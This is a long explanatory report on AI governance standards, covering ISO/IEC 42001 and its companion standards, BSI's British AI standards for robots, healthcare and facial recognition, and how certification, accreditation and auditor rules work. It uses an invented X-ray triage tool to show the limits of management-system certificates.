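Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements that matter for safety, including risk and impact assessments. It also requires the organisation to set objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable", and to decide who will achieve them, with what resources and by when.

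Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to decide what skills its AI work needs, make sure staff have them and keep evidence that they do. The organisation must also control its documents so that people use the current version and records aren't lost.

Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans. It must repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever it makes or proposes significant changes. The organisation sets the intervals, and no clause gives a maximum. It must also put its chosen controls in place, check whether they work, and monitor relevant products and services from suppliers.

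Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires the organisation to measure results, have objective and impartial people carry out internal audits, and report the findings to senior managers.

Clause 10, on improvement, covers failures to meet a requirement (nonconformities). The organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and later review whether its remedy worked.

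### How an organisation assesses and accepts a risk

The organisation first writes criteria to help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. SC 42 doesn't set limits on acceptable risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that these limits have to come from the context, a contract or the law.

The organisation then carries out a risk assessment, in which it identifies risks, estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood, compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for action. The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when staff repeat it.

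The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which is even broader than the ISO 31000 definition because it leaves out objectives. Clause 6 requires a company to assess consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies", so it can't consider only itself, as the definition alone would allow. A note also allows companies to use the product safety definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which would be a good choice for those whose products can injure people.

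The organisation's impact assessment covers only how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) adds the relevant demographic groups and the system's complexity to this list. The guidance in Annex B suggests considering people's legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being, and human rights.

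The separate impact assessment matters because a company can lower its own risk, by buying insurance for example, without making anyone safer. The company must then "consider" the impact assessment in its risk assessment, which is a weak requirement because it can consider a serious impact and go ahead anyway.

After the assessments, the organisation decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares those controls with the list in Annex A to make sure it has not missed any. It then records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding controls. An organisation may exclude an Annex A control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. It may also add controls of its own.

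Finally, a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. Clause 6 is worded more loosely here than NIST's AI RMF, which includes the outcome that residual risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. The clause requires the manager's approval but does not require the residual risk to meet the organisation's criteria. An auditor would probably still ask why a manager had accepted a risk that the organisation's own criteria ruled out.

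These documents should connect so that someone who finds a fault can trace it back through them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) gives the example of a credit approval system that scores 0.65 on a test for unequal treatment of men and women, below the minimum of 0.80. From the failed test, an investigator can go back to the planned remedy (adjusting the weight of each group in the data), then to the risk of discrimination, the objective of fair credit decisions, and finally the company's policy. The 0.80 minimum comes from US employment discrimination guidelines, not from ISO/IEC 42001.

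### The 38 controls in Annex A

The controls fall into nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Responsibilities, and a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people involved |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The process, the records, and effects on individuals and society |
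| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Where data comes from, its quality and its preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for users, reports of harm, and news of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use, and use as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Who is responsible for what, suppliers, and customers' needs |

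Three of them show what the list can and cannot do for safety.

Under A.6.2.4, the organisation defines measures to verify and validate a system, and specifies criteria for using them. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it works for its intended purpose. The control does not name any tests, so the developer has to look for them elsewhere, such as in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the life cycle controls to items on safety, security and robustness in the foundation's testing framework.

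Control A.6.2.6 covers systems in use. At a minimum, the organisation plans how it will monitor the system and its performance, repair and update it, and provide support. Monitoring could detect the kind of decline Westmoor hospital saw after it replaced its X-ray machines.

A.3.3 calls for a process through which people can report concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. If, for example, an engineer believes that her manager left bad results out of a safety report, Annex B recommends that she be able to report this anonymously or in confidence, that qualified people with the power to act investigate it, and that the organisation protect her from reprisals. But organisations don't have to explain in the statement of applicability why they departed from Annex B, so hers might provide only an email address.

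None of the 38 controls specifically covers switching off a system that does not behave as intended, whereas MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF does. An organisation that needs an off switch has to identify that need in its risk assessment and add the control itself.

### Two companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have processes for assessing risk and impact but gives little detail on how to run them. Two other SC 42 standards provide that detail. BSI sells both, and free information about them comes mainly from official previews, NIST's comparison tables and scholars' accounts.

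ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) lists its activities:

- communicating with the people concerned
- establishing the context
- assessing and treating risks
- monitoring and reviewing the results
- recording and reporting them

NIST's comparison with the AI RMF shows that the standard also covers leadership, roles and resources, which overlap with the Govern function.

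*AI Cards* (2024), which draws on a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, objects that the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty "without relation to potential harms to individuals". This is a weakness in a guide to AI safety, but it matters less when a company uses ISO/IEC 23894 alongside ISO/IEC 42001, because the company then has to assess the consequences for individuals.

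The other companion, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, came out in 2025. NIST's comparison, based on a draft, lists clauses on who is responsible for an assessment, who approves it, and how to record, report, monitor and review it.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that, of the three, organisations can be certified only against ISO/IEC 42001. The other two contain only guidance. The British editions in this table come from BSI and the AI Standards Hub.

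| Standard | British edition | Subject | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | The AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 | How to manage AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | How to assess a system's impact | No |

A supplier that advertises a certificate for ISO/IEC 23894 has misunderstood the document, or hopes that its customers have.

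### The maker of the X-ray tool applies for a certificate

If the fictional company that supplied Westmoor's tool for sorting the X-ray queue wanted a certificate, most of its preparation would consist of producing records.

SIS Certifications, a company that sells certification, published a checklist called *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024). It has more than 40 entries and a warning that it reflects one person's understanding. The first entry, a manual, has no clause number, and no clause in the standard requires a manual. A shorter list for the X-ray company might look like this.

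| Subject | What the company documents | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Context and leadership | That it develops and supplies the tool, and that the management system covers this product | The written scope, the AI policy, and evidence that staff know the policy |
| Risk | That the tool may miss urgent cases, and what this could mean for patients, hospitals and the company | The risk criteria, the method and the results |
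| Impact | The intended use, which is sorting the queue, and a foreseeable misuse, which is leaving unmarked images unread | The dated assessment, and signs that it influenced the risk assessment |
| Treatment | Plans to add training images and warn hospitals of the tool's limits | The statement of applicability, the treatment plan, and a manager's acceptance of the residual risk |
| Support | The skills needed to label X-rays and test the tool | Qualifications and training records |
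| Operation | Plans for testing, release and monitoring | Test results, release approvals and event logs |
| Checking and correction | Complaints, internal audits and remedies | Audit reports, minutes of management reviews, and evidence that the remedies worked |

The statement of applicability might exclude the three controls on use on the grounds that hospitals, not the company, use the tool. A good auditor would test that reason. If the company's staff use AI to label training images, for instance, the exclusion looks doubtful.

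Suppose the company decides that the tool may miss no more than 5% of urgent cases. It tests the tool on 1,000 urgent images, 980 from fixed machines and 20 from portable bedside ones. The tool misses 25 of the 980 and 5 of the 20, a total of 30, or 3%, which is the figure in the brochure. The company has a criterion, a test plan, a result within the limit and a manager's signature, so the auditor may well find nothing wrong.

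But the tool has missed a quarter of the bedside cases. At Westmoor, a fifth of the urgent cases come from portable machines. With the same miss rates, the tool would miss about 7% of urgent cases there, which is above the company's own limit:

0.8 × 2.55% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.0%

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, so the company could have chosen a limit of 15% instead of 5%. No clause specifically requires the company to report bedside images separately, compare the tool with the radiographers it replaces, or publish its results. The auditor does not have to run the tool on any X-rays.

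A careful auditor could still find the problem. The impact assessment should identify patients too ill to leave their beds among the groups the tool affects, and control A.7.4 calls for data quality requirements. The auditor could then ask why the company thought 20 images were enough. Whether the auditor finds the problem depends largely on whether they know how hospitals take X-rays.

The management system becomes more useful once Westmoor complains. If the company has adopted control A.8.3, it has a channel for reports of harm. When the company's next risk assessment shows that the bedside problem needs treatment, it must treat the problem and check that the treatment works. It could collect more bedside images or tell hospitals to use the tool only with fixed machines. A manager could also accept the risk, and the company could keep selling the tool unchanged. Any of these could meet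 the standard if the company keeps the right records, but only the first two would help patients.

### Does governing a company govern its products?

One reason for a management standard is that AI products change. A test of the X-ray tool covers one version on one set of images, and the result may no longer hold after the next update or when a hospital buys new machines. SC 42 cites systems that keep learning during use as one reason AI needs special attention. Passing a single product test doesn't guarantee that a company will test each new version, as a company with good habits will.

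Organisations also cause many of the faults in their products. The X-ray company had too few bedside images because nobody was responsible for comparing its data with what hospitals would use. Fixing that would improve its next product as well as this one. A management standard can cover products that don't exist yet, whereas a committee would need about three years to write a separate standard for each kind of AI.

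The main objection is that a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a dangerous system. The company chooses the criteria, the tests and the level of risk it will accept, and the auditor checks that it did what it planned. A certificate therefore does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) likewise says that, for AI that controls physical machines, the standard neither prescribes a technical design nor certifies that the finished system is safe or secure. A certificate could even do harm if a hospital relied on it instead of running its own tests.

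Defenders of the standard can reply that nobody should use it alone. Other methods examine the product. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, whose assessors go through a single system step by step and collect evidence on six subjects, including reliability, fairness, and safety and security. CEDAR-42001 is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It leaves the auditor's verdict on the organisation unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system. Its creators tested it retrospectively on the 2023 Cruise robotaxi accident, in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

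The records also make it harder for a company to ignore a danger it knows about. If a manager at the X-ray company signs a document that accepts a 25% miss rate for bedside patients, a court or regulator may later read it. But a company that never split its results by machine can more easily say it did not know, which gives it some reason not to examine its results closely. The quality of the impact assessment and of the auditor's questions is therefore important.

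The reply works fairly well for the X-ray tool, because a medical regulator can examine the device itself. It is much less convincing for the most advanced general-purpose models. Without an agreed limit on catastrophic risk, a developer could meet all seven clauses while using criteria that most outsiders would consider reckless.

Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking for the scope, the risk criteria, the statement of applicability and the test results for each group of users or patients. The company has to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it may decide not to share the list with a customer. A hospital that wants these documents should require them in the purchase contract.

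## Which AI standards has BSI written itself, and what do they ask for?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation and any AI system, so it can't detail the harms that one kind of product might cause. The few AI standards that BSI has developed in Britain are much narrower. The most substantial cover robots, AI for healthcare, and facial recognition cameras.

| Standard | Subject | Type of document | Can an auditor certify against it? |
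|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611:2023 | Ethical design of robots | Guide, with advice only | No |
| BS 30440:2023 | AI products for healthcare | Specification, with requirements | Yes, product by product |
| BS 9347:2024 | Facial recognition in video surveillance | Code of practice, with recommendations | Not in the strict sense, though a company can say it follows the code |

### BS 8611: the ethical hazards of robots

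The standard ISO 12100 sets out a safety routine for designers of machinery. They list what could hurt someone, estimate the risk, change the design to remove it where they can, add guards where they can't, and warn users about whatever is left. BS 8611 extends this routine to psychological, social and environmental harm.

BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment, according to Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* (2020). An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Suppose a care robot convinces a lonely man that it is fond of him. An ordinary safety assessment might find nothing wrong because the robot has not injured him, but under BS 8611 the deception is a hazard that the designer should deal with.

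The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. For each one, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and to check that the remedy works. Designers should make each risk as low as reasonably practicable, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on a machinery trade site. As a general principle, a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a person doing the same thing.

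That comparison gives designers an upper limit, which neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it is hard to apply. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, so a designer would struggle to show that a robot carer misleads patients less than a human carer would.

The guide also covers robots that learn. Two robots that leave the factory identical may learn different behaviours and so pose different risks. Designers and operators should therefore have a way to identify how each one has changed.

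#### A robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories and chats through an internet connection. Parents can watch, listen and speak through the bear. Winfield and Winkle gave a medium rating to the risk that a child would play with it obsessively, and suggested that the bear should sometimes say it needs to sleep.

The child-minding function raised more serious problems. A child who can't tell whether her parents are listening may tell the bear a secret that they overhear. Using the parents' own voices when they speak through the bear would help with that. But parents might also come to rely on the bear to look after the child, and Winfield and Winkle thought this risk serious enough that the designers should consider removing the function. An assessment limited to physical hazards, such as tripping over the bear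 or an overheating battery, would have given the designers no reason to remove it.

They also found five hazards missing from the standard's list. One was weak security, which could let a stranger take control of the bear. Another was the lack of data logs, without which nobody could work out why an accident had happened.

Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, used the BS 8611 list with a real humanoid robot called Ari. In one scenario, Ari watches a user's face for signs of loneliness and offers to set up a video call with a relative. The researchers asked what would happen if Ari did this more often than the user expected, with more autonomy, or with the opposite effect. They recorded 11 hazards for this function, nine of them on the list. One was loss of autonomy, because a user who relies on Ari for every call may lose the skill or the initiative to call anyone unaided.

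The other two were new. A user whom Ari keeps treating as lonely may start to doubt their own feelings, or come to think of company as a cure for feeling bad rather than a pleasure. The workshop had only five participants, all of whom had co-written the paper, and they did not have time to discuss every function fully. The workshop is decent evidence that designers can use the list and that the list is incomplete. Neither study measured whether the method makes robots less harmful in use.

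#### The 2023 edition

BSI's robotics committee, AMT/10/1, is responsible for BS 8611. The people who developed the first edition included engineers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. They drew partly on principles of robotics from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK research funder.

The committee then gathered information on new types of robots and the problems they brought. The resulting edition replaced the 2016 text in March 2023. According to BSI (2023), it has an updated table of hazards and revised clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. BSI warned in its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, that the suggested remedies might not be enough in every situation.

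The 2016 foreword to BS 8611 rules out any claim of compliance with it, so robot makers cannot properly advertise their products as compliant. The foreword also says that the guide does not cover autonomous systems without a body. The 2023 edition is still about robots, although a chatbot can deceive its users or encourage dependence just as easily as a robot can.

### BS 30440: evidence about a healthcare product

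BS 30440 began with guidance that Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, had tried out. Hundreds of documents already gave advice on AI in healthcare, but BSI's *Champion safety and ethics* explains that none of them gave an auditor something concrete to check. BSI therefore brought together a panel from industry, government and healthcare, and published the 34-page standard in July 2023.

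*Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes 18 criteria across five phases of a product's life. Each criterion has clauses an auditor can check. A developer can go through the phases in any order but has to address every criterion. The evidence for the tool that sorts Westmoor's X-ray queue might look like this.

| Phase | What the tool's maker might have to show |
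|---|---|
| Inception | Hospitals need help with urgent X-rays, and radiologists and patients had a say in the plans |
| Development | Where the training images came from, and how many were from bedside machines |
| Validation | How many urgent cases the tool misses in each group of patients |
| Deployment | Radiologists at a real hospital still read the images that the tool does not mark |
| Monitoring | Miss rates over time, and a plan for when a hospital replaces its machines |

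Together, the evidence should show that the product benefits patients, performs well enough, fits safely into hospital work and produces good outcomes for all groups. The panel also included criteria on carbon emissions, which the public strongly supported in consultation. Human factors, meaning how people work with the product, are part of all five phases. Part of the technical background comes from the University of York's guidance on assuring the safety of machine learning, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*.

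BS 30440 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in that its certificate applies to a product. The auditor judges the evidence for this particular tool, including whether it works for all patients. That auditor should be much less likely to accept the X-ray company's overall miss rate of 3%, because the supporting evidence includes only 20 bedside images.

The standard still has limits as a test of a product. The auditor evaluates evidence assembled by the developer, rather than running the tool on new X-rays. Much of the assessment also concerns how the developer built the product. Sujan and colleagues write of "sufficient levels of performance" without giving a figure, and no single figure could suit both an X-ray tool and a rota planner.

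BS 30440 could be most useful for products that no medical regulator examines. Sujan and colleagues cite software for resource planning, logistics, and general health and well-being. The regulator already examines tools for reading X-rays, but it may never examine an app that decides how many nurses a ward needs.

BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) encourages hospitals to make a certificate a condition of purchase. Public evidence that they do so is scarce. This matters because developers have little reason to pay for an audit that no customer wants.

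### BS 9347: facial recognition in video surveillance

The British Security Industry Association, a trade body, set up a group on facial recognition in 2020 and published an ethical and legal guide, which became the first template for BS 9347. Security World Market's *World's first code of practice on ethical use of facial recognition* describes the standard as "written for the industry, by the industry", apparently as praise. The industry knows how people install and run these systems, but it also earns money from them, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the standard's advice on when to use facial recognition.

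BSI's *Facial recognition technology* (2024) lists six principles. Someone should be accountable for the system, and people should stay in control of it. The system should protect personal data, work safely and reliably, and treat everyone fairly. Its owner should be open about its use and able to explain its results. The code applies to open surveillance, whether live or from recordings. It excludes covert surveillance, such as operations under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, and home use.

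These principles are broad enough to fit almost any AI system. The code is more specific when it applies them to the supply chain, from deciding whether the buyer needs facial recognition at all to purchase, installation and use. Under the code, everyone in the chain should keep certain policies in place and regularly review the system's ethics. The parties depend on one another because the supplier controls the training data, the installer sets the camera angles, and the operator decides what happens after a match.

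The code also distinguishes identification, which looks for particular people in a crowd, from verification, which checks that someone is who they claim to be, for instance at an office door. A verification system may work by itself, but its training data should cover a range of demographic groups, lighting conditions and angles. For identification, a person should confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

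An invented example shows why that check matters. A stadium admits 50,000 people, ten of whom are banned. Its face recognition system spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. With nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones, about 85% of the alerts are wrong, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of the visitors who aren't banned. If a tenth of the crowd belongs to a group that the system is five times as likely to misidentify as other visitors, over a third of the people it wrongly flags will come from that group. A human check helps only if the guard compares the faces instead of trusting the screen.

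BS 9347 is a code of practice made up of recommendations, so a stadium may leave out human involvement in identification unless a contract or law demands it, although BSI's *Guide to safe and ethical use of facial recognition tools launched* states that the standard "requires" it. BSI thinks public buyers will probably make the code mandatory in future. That forecast is weak evidence of demand because BSI sells the document, which costs non-members £244 according to Biometric Update's *BSI offers code of practice for ethical facial recognition use*. As with BS 30440, there is little public evidence so far of who uses the code.

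### New British documents in 2026

BSI used the faster PAS format for its most recent British work on AI. PAS 1958, launched in April 2026, is a free guide to data standards in construction. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, had held workshops with construction professionals on preparing for AI. They concluded that the sector needed an explanation of how existing standards fit together, not new ones, according to nima's *Building the AI standards landscape* (2025). PAS 1958 may reduce confusion among builders, and BSI's *Built environment data and information standards landscape guide* argues that the risk from wrong or inconsistent information grows as AI generates more information. But PAS 1958 contains little about the safety of AI systems themselves.

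A guide on adopting and operating generative AI is closer to the subject. BSI and Innovate UK chose it as one of four topics from small businesses' proposals for new standards, and drafting was due to begin on 19 May. According to BSI's *The Standards Challenge Fund* (2026), the guide will provide a framework for designing, securing and running generative AI that delivers "long-term value". Although it will cover security, its main aim seems to be value to the business.

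PAS 1881:2026, a specification for keeping trials of automated vehicles safe, deals more directly with physical danger. BSI put a draft out for about four weeks of comments, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club. The government's centre for connected and autonomous vehicles sponsored the specification with the Department for Transport. A trial has a vehicle, a route and an organiser, so writing requirements for one is much easier than writing them for AI in general.

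### Why BSI has written so few

A standard with a narrow subject can name harms and remedies precisely. A committee working on robots can discuss a child's attachment to a toy, and one working on surveillance can distinguish a stadium gate from an office door. A narrow subject also makes it easier to work out who might be hurt and ask them. Patients and members of the public contributed to BS 30440 in writing and through a focus group, and BS 8611 lists organisations that can help designers consult the public. BS 9347 aims to protect the dignity and rights of people scanned by cameras, although the sellers' trade body supplied its first template.

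BSI's policy is to adopt international standards wherever it can. In its *Written evidence submitted by the British Standards Institution to the Ofcom consultation*, BSI told the communications regulator that more than 85% of the UK catalogue is international or European. Most of the BSI documents on the AI Standards Hub's AI list are too, and BS 9347 is one of the few British ones. BSI argues that this policy helps trade, because exporters can follow the same international standard at home and abroad, while a purely British one may mean doing some of the work twice.

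BSI also sees British documents as a way to gain an early lead in international standards, because a PAS or Flex can become the starting point for a new ISO standard. A successful British document may therefore be replaced by an international one, as BS 18477, on fair service for vulnerable customers, was in 2022. Sujan and colleagues hoped that BS 30440 would serve as a testbed for international work on healthcare AI.

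BSI does not appear to have a British standard for the most capable general-purpose models, or to be writing one. Its committee ART/1 is handling *PD ISO/IEC/TS 25568 Information technology*, a document on the risks of generative AI, but the text comes from ISO and IEC. BSI has also discussed chatbot safety with Ofcom and argued for a standard on AI literacy to help users recognise when they are dealing with AI. An international text makes sense for models sold worldwide, though it means Britain has only one vote on the content.

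The gap also weakens BSI's existing standards. BS 30440 assumes that a supplier knows, or can find out, how its product's model was designed. A company that builds a symptom checker on another developer's language model often can't find out. Sujan and colleagues write that such a supplier would not comply unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and that the standard does not yet address this. In 2023 they described this as a problem for future products, but health chatbots are now commonly built on other developers' models.

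## Who checks compliance, and who checks the checkers?

A hospital can rarely inspect an AI supplier's records itself, so it has to rely on what others tell it. If the supplier follows ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital may see a certificate from an auditing company paid by the supplier. If the supplier follows the AI RMF, the hospital usually has only the supplier's word, because NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

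### The chain behind a certificate

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits the organisation and decides whether to certify it. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

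In November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). BSI already had accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, and it added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). ISOQAR, one of BSI's competitors, also has UKAS accreditation, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

Accreditation bodies review a certifier's procedures and watch its auditors at work. India's accreditation board, NABCB, has published its review form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier writes down which of its procedures meets each requirement, and the board's assessors mark each entry yes or no and add comments. For its pilot, UKAS observed audits in the UK, the US, China and India. The first group had seven certification bodies,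 including BSI, and the second had 12 more.

Nobody in this chain has to test an AI product. A UKAS assessor might watch BSI's auditor read the test results for Westmoor's X-ray tool without either of them running the tool.

### What the audit covers, and what the certificate can leave out

In the first stage of the first audit, auditors review the organisation's documents and its readiness. In the second, they return to look for evidence that staff follow those documents. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the organisation has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment, and whether it has achieved its own objectives. They must also know the laws that apply to AI, although according to a note in the rules, the audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

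A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years and for a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. The client must promptly tell the certifier about anything that could affect its management system. The examples include a new owner and changes in key staff, but not a new model.

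The certificate also has a scope, which lists the activities, products and sites it covers. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The X-ray company therefore couldn't certify its tool and leave out the team that labels the training images. If it rents computers from a cloud provider, its risk assessment must cover that too. But it could certify the part of the business that makes the queue-sorting tool and leave out the part that makes a tool for diagnosing cancer. A hospital buying the cancer tool might see the certificate on the company's website and not notice that it doesn't cover that tool.

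Several rules are meant to prevent that mistake. The company may not imply that the certificate covers anything outside its scope, or put the certifier's mark on a product. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Anyone can ask the certifier for the scope, and the certifier may withhold it only in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

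Publicity about certificates is often less precise than this. When announcing BSI's accreditation, UKAS described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice, which an audit of a management system cannot ensure. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), about a company that supplies AI to the defence sector, more carefully describes an audit of the company's governance.

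### ISO/IEC 42006: requirements for the auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already set general rules for bodies that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added rules specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). SC 42 prepared the new standard, according to its foreword, though Quinn, in *UK Sets Global Benchmark With New ISO For AI Auditors*, credited BSI with creating it.

#### Competence

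Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- recent experience of at least three management system audits, or ten days of auditing

One year of AI-related work is a low bar for someone who has to judge the evidence of an advanced model developer. The audit team can bring in technical experts, who may advise but not act as auditors. Lead auditors are supposed to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced colleague. Few people could have done so in 2025, so three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

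Every member of the team must know the processes, technologies and risks of the client's business. This requirement may be more useful, since the X-ray company's auditor would need that knowledge to question its 20 bedside images. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

#### Audit time

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how many people do AI-related work and on the client's role. The auditing firm Sensiba gives figures in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, and the table shows some of them in auditor days. An AI producer is responsible for a product's whole life cycle, from design to deployment.

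| People in AI-related work | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose the X-ray company has 40 such people and counts as a producer. Its auditors get 8.5 days, or 68 hours at eight hours a day. If they spent all 68 hours on the 38 controls in Annex A, they would have less than two hours for each, and they also have to cover seven clauses and write a report. That leaves enough time to check whether records exist and to examine a few closely.

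The client supplies the headcount, so it can make the audit shorter and cheaper by leaving people out. If the X-ray company left out 15 contractors who label images, its headcount would fall to 25 and the audit would shrink to seven days. Sensiba lists contractors and support teams among the groups that companies often miss. Headcount is a poor guide to risk, since ten people can build a very risky product. Certifiers have to consider the risks of a client's products when they set the audit's length, so they can add days, but a client comparing quotes may prefer a certifier that doesn't.

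#### Impartiality and access

A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It can teach public courses if the content is generic. During an audit, it can point out a weakness but not recommend a specific remedy. It may not outsource the work to another company.

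Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. If the certifier can't audit the management system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. This gives auditors some power over a secretive developer, but only if they are willing to use it on a client who pays them.

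### BSI's warning about a "wild west"

When BSI published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, its global digital director warned of "a 'wild west' of unchecked providers" and "radically different levels of assessment". According to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, BSI said that qualified auditors were scarce and that AI developers provided many of the assurance services sold in Britain. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that also sells assurance may judge leniently the methods it uses itself.

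BSI also benefits from the warning, because accredited auditors gain customers if buyers come to distrust unaccredited ones. BSI repeated the phrase in its November 2025 press release about its accreditation, along with figures from its survey on AI investment and an invitation to seek BSI certification.

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the sales page for the British edition of the standard, describes compliance as now "necessary" for certifiers, which is true for those that want accreditation. Others can still sell audits and issue certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

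### Publisher and certifier in one group

BSI takes part in writing standards, sells them, comments publicly on how badly companies need them, and certifies companies against them. It therefore has a commercial interest in standards that auditors can certify and in customers who worry about not having a certificate. Its status as the national standards body also helps it sell. *AI Foundation Framework* (2026), a brochure for one of BSI's AI services, includes the line "We wrote the standards that became the international standards for managing AI". This overstates BSI's role in ISO/IEC 42001, to which it contributed experts and one vote.

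BSI's rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern advice. Under its *Disclaimer*, a client that has received consultancy from any company in the group must wait two years before BSI can certify it. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which lists its AI services, carries a similar notice. According to BSI's *Certification Business Policy*, the group also has independent impartiality committees. The ring fence keeps money from the standards work out of the commercial businesses.

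BSI answers doubts about its double role by saying that impartiality is "the governing principle" of its services and that outside bodies check this. It has a good case on ISO/IEC 42001. An international committee controls the text, and three accreditation bodies have examined BSI's work. Competitors can certify against the standard on the same terms, so a company that finds BSI too strict or too expensive can go to ISOQAR instead.

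The organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor, at BSI and elsewhere. This is a weakness because a certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Accreditation is the main safeguard. The rules against consultancy don't address this problem, nor do they stop a certifier's parent company from publishing standards or warning the public that standards are lacking.

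Outsiders have little information for judging how strict BSI is. BSI suspends clients only "under exceptional circumstances" and does not publish complaints about itself or its clients unless a court requires it. Its online directory shows whether a certificate is current, is suspended, or was withdrawn in the last month. After that, a buyer may not be able to tell a company that lost its certificate from one that never had one.

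### The schemes BSI introduced in 2026

BSI now also sells checks on AI products. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported three new schemes in October.

BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes the first, which is for systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, or infer their emotions. BSI checks the technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence against the EU AI Act's requirements. These requirements are the firmest of the three sets because a legislature wrote them and the supplier cannot choose easier ones.

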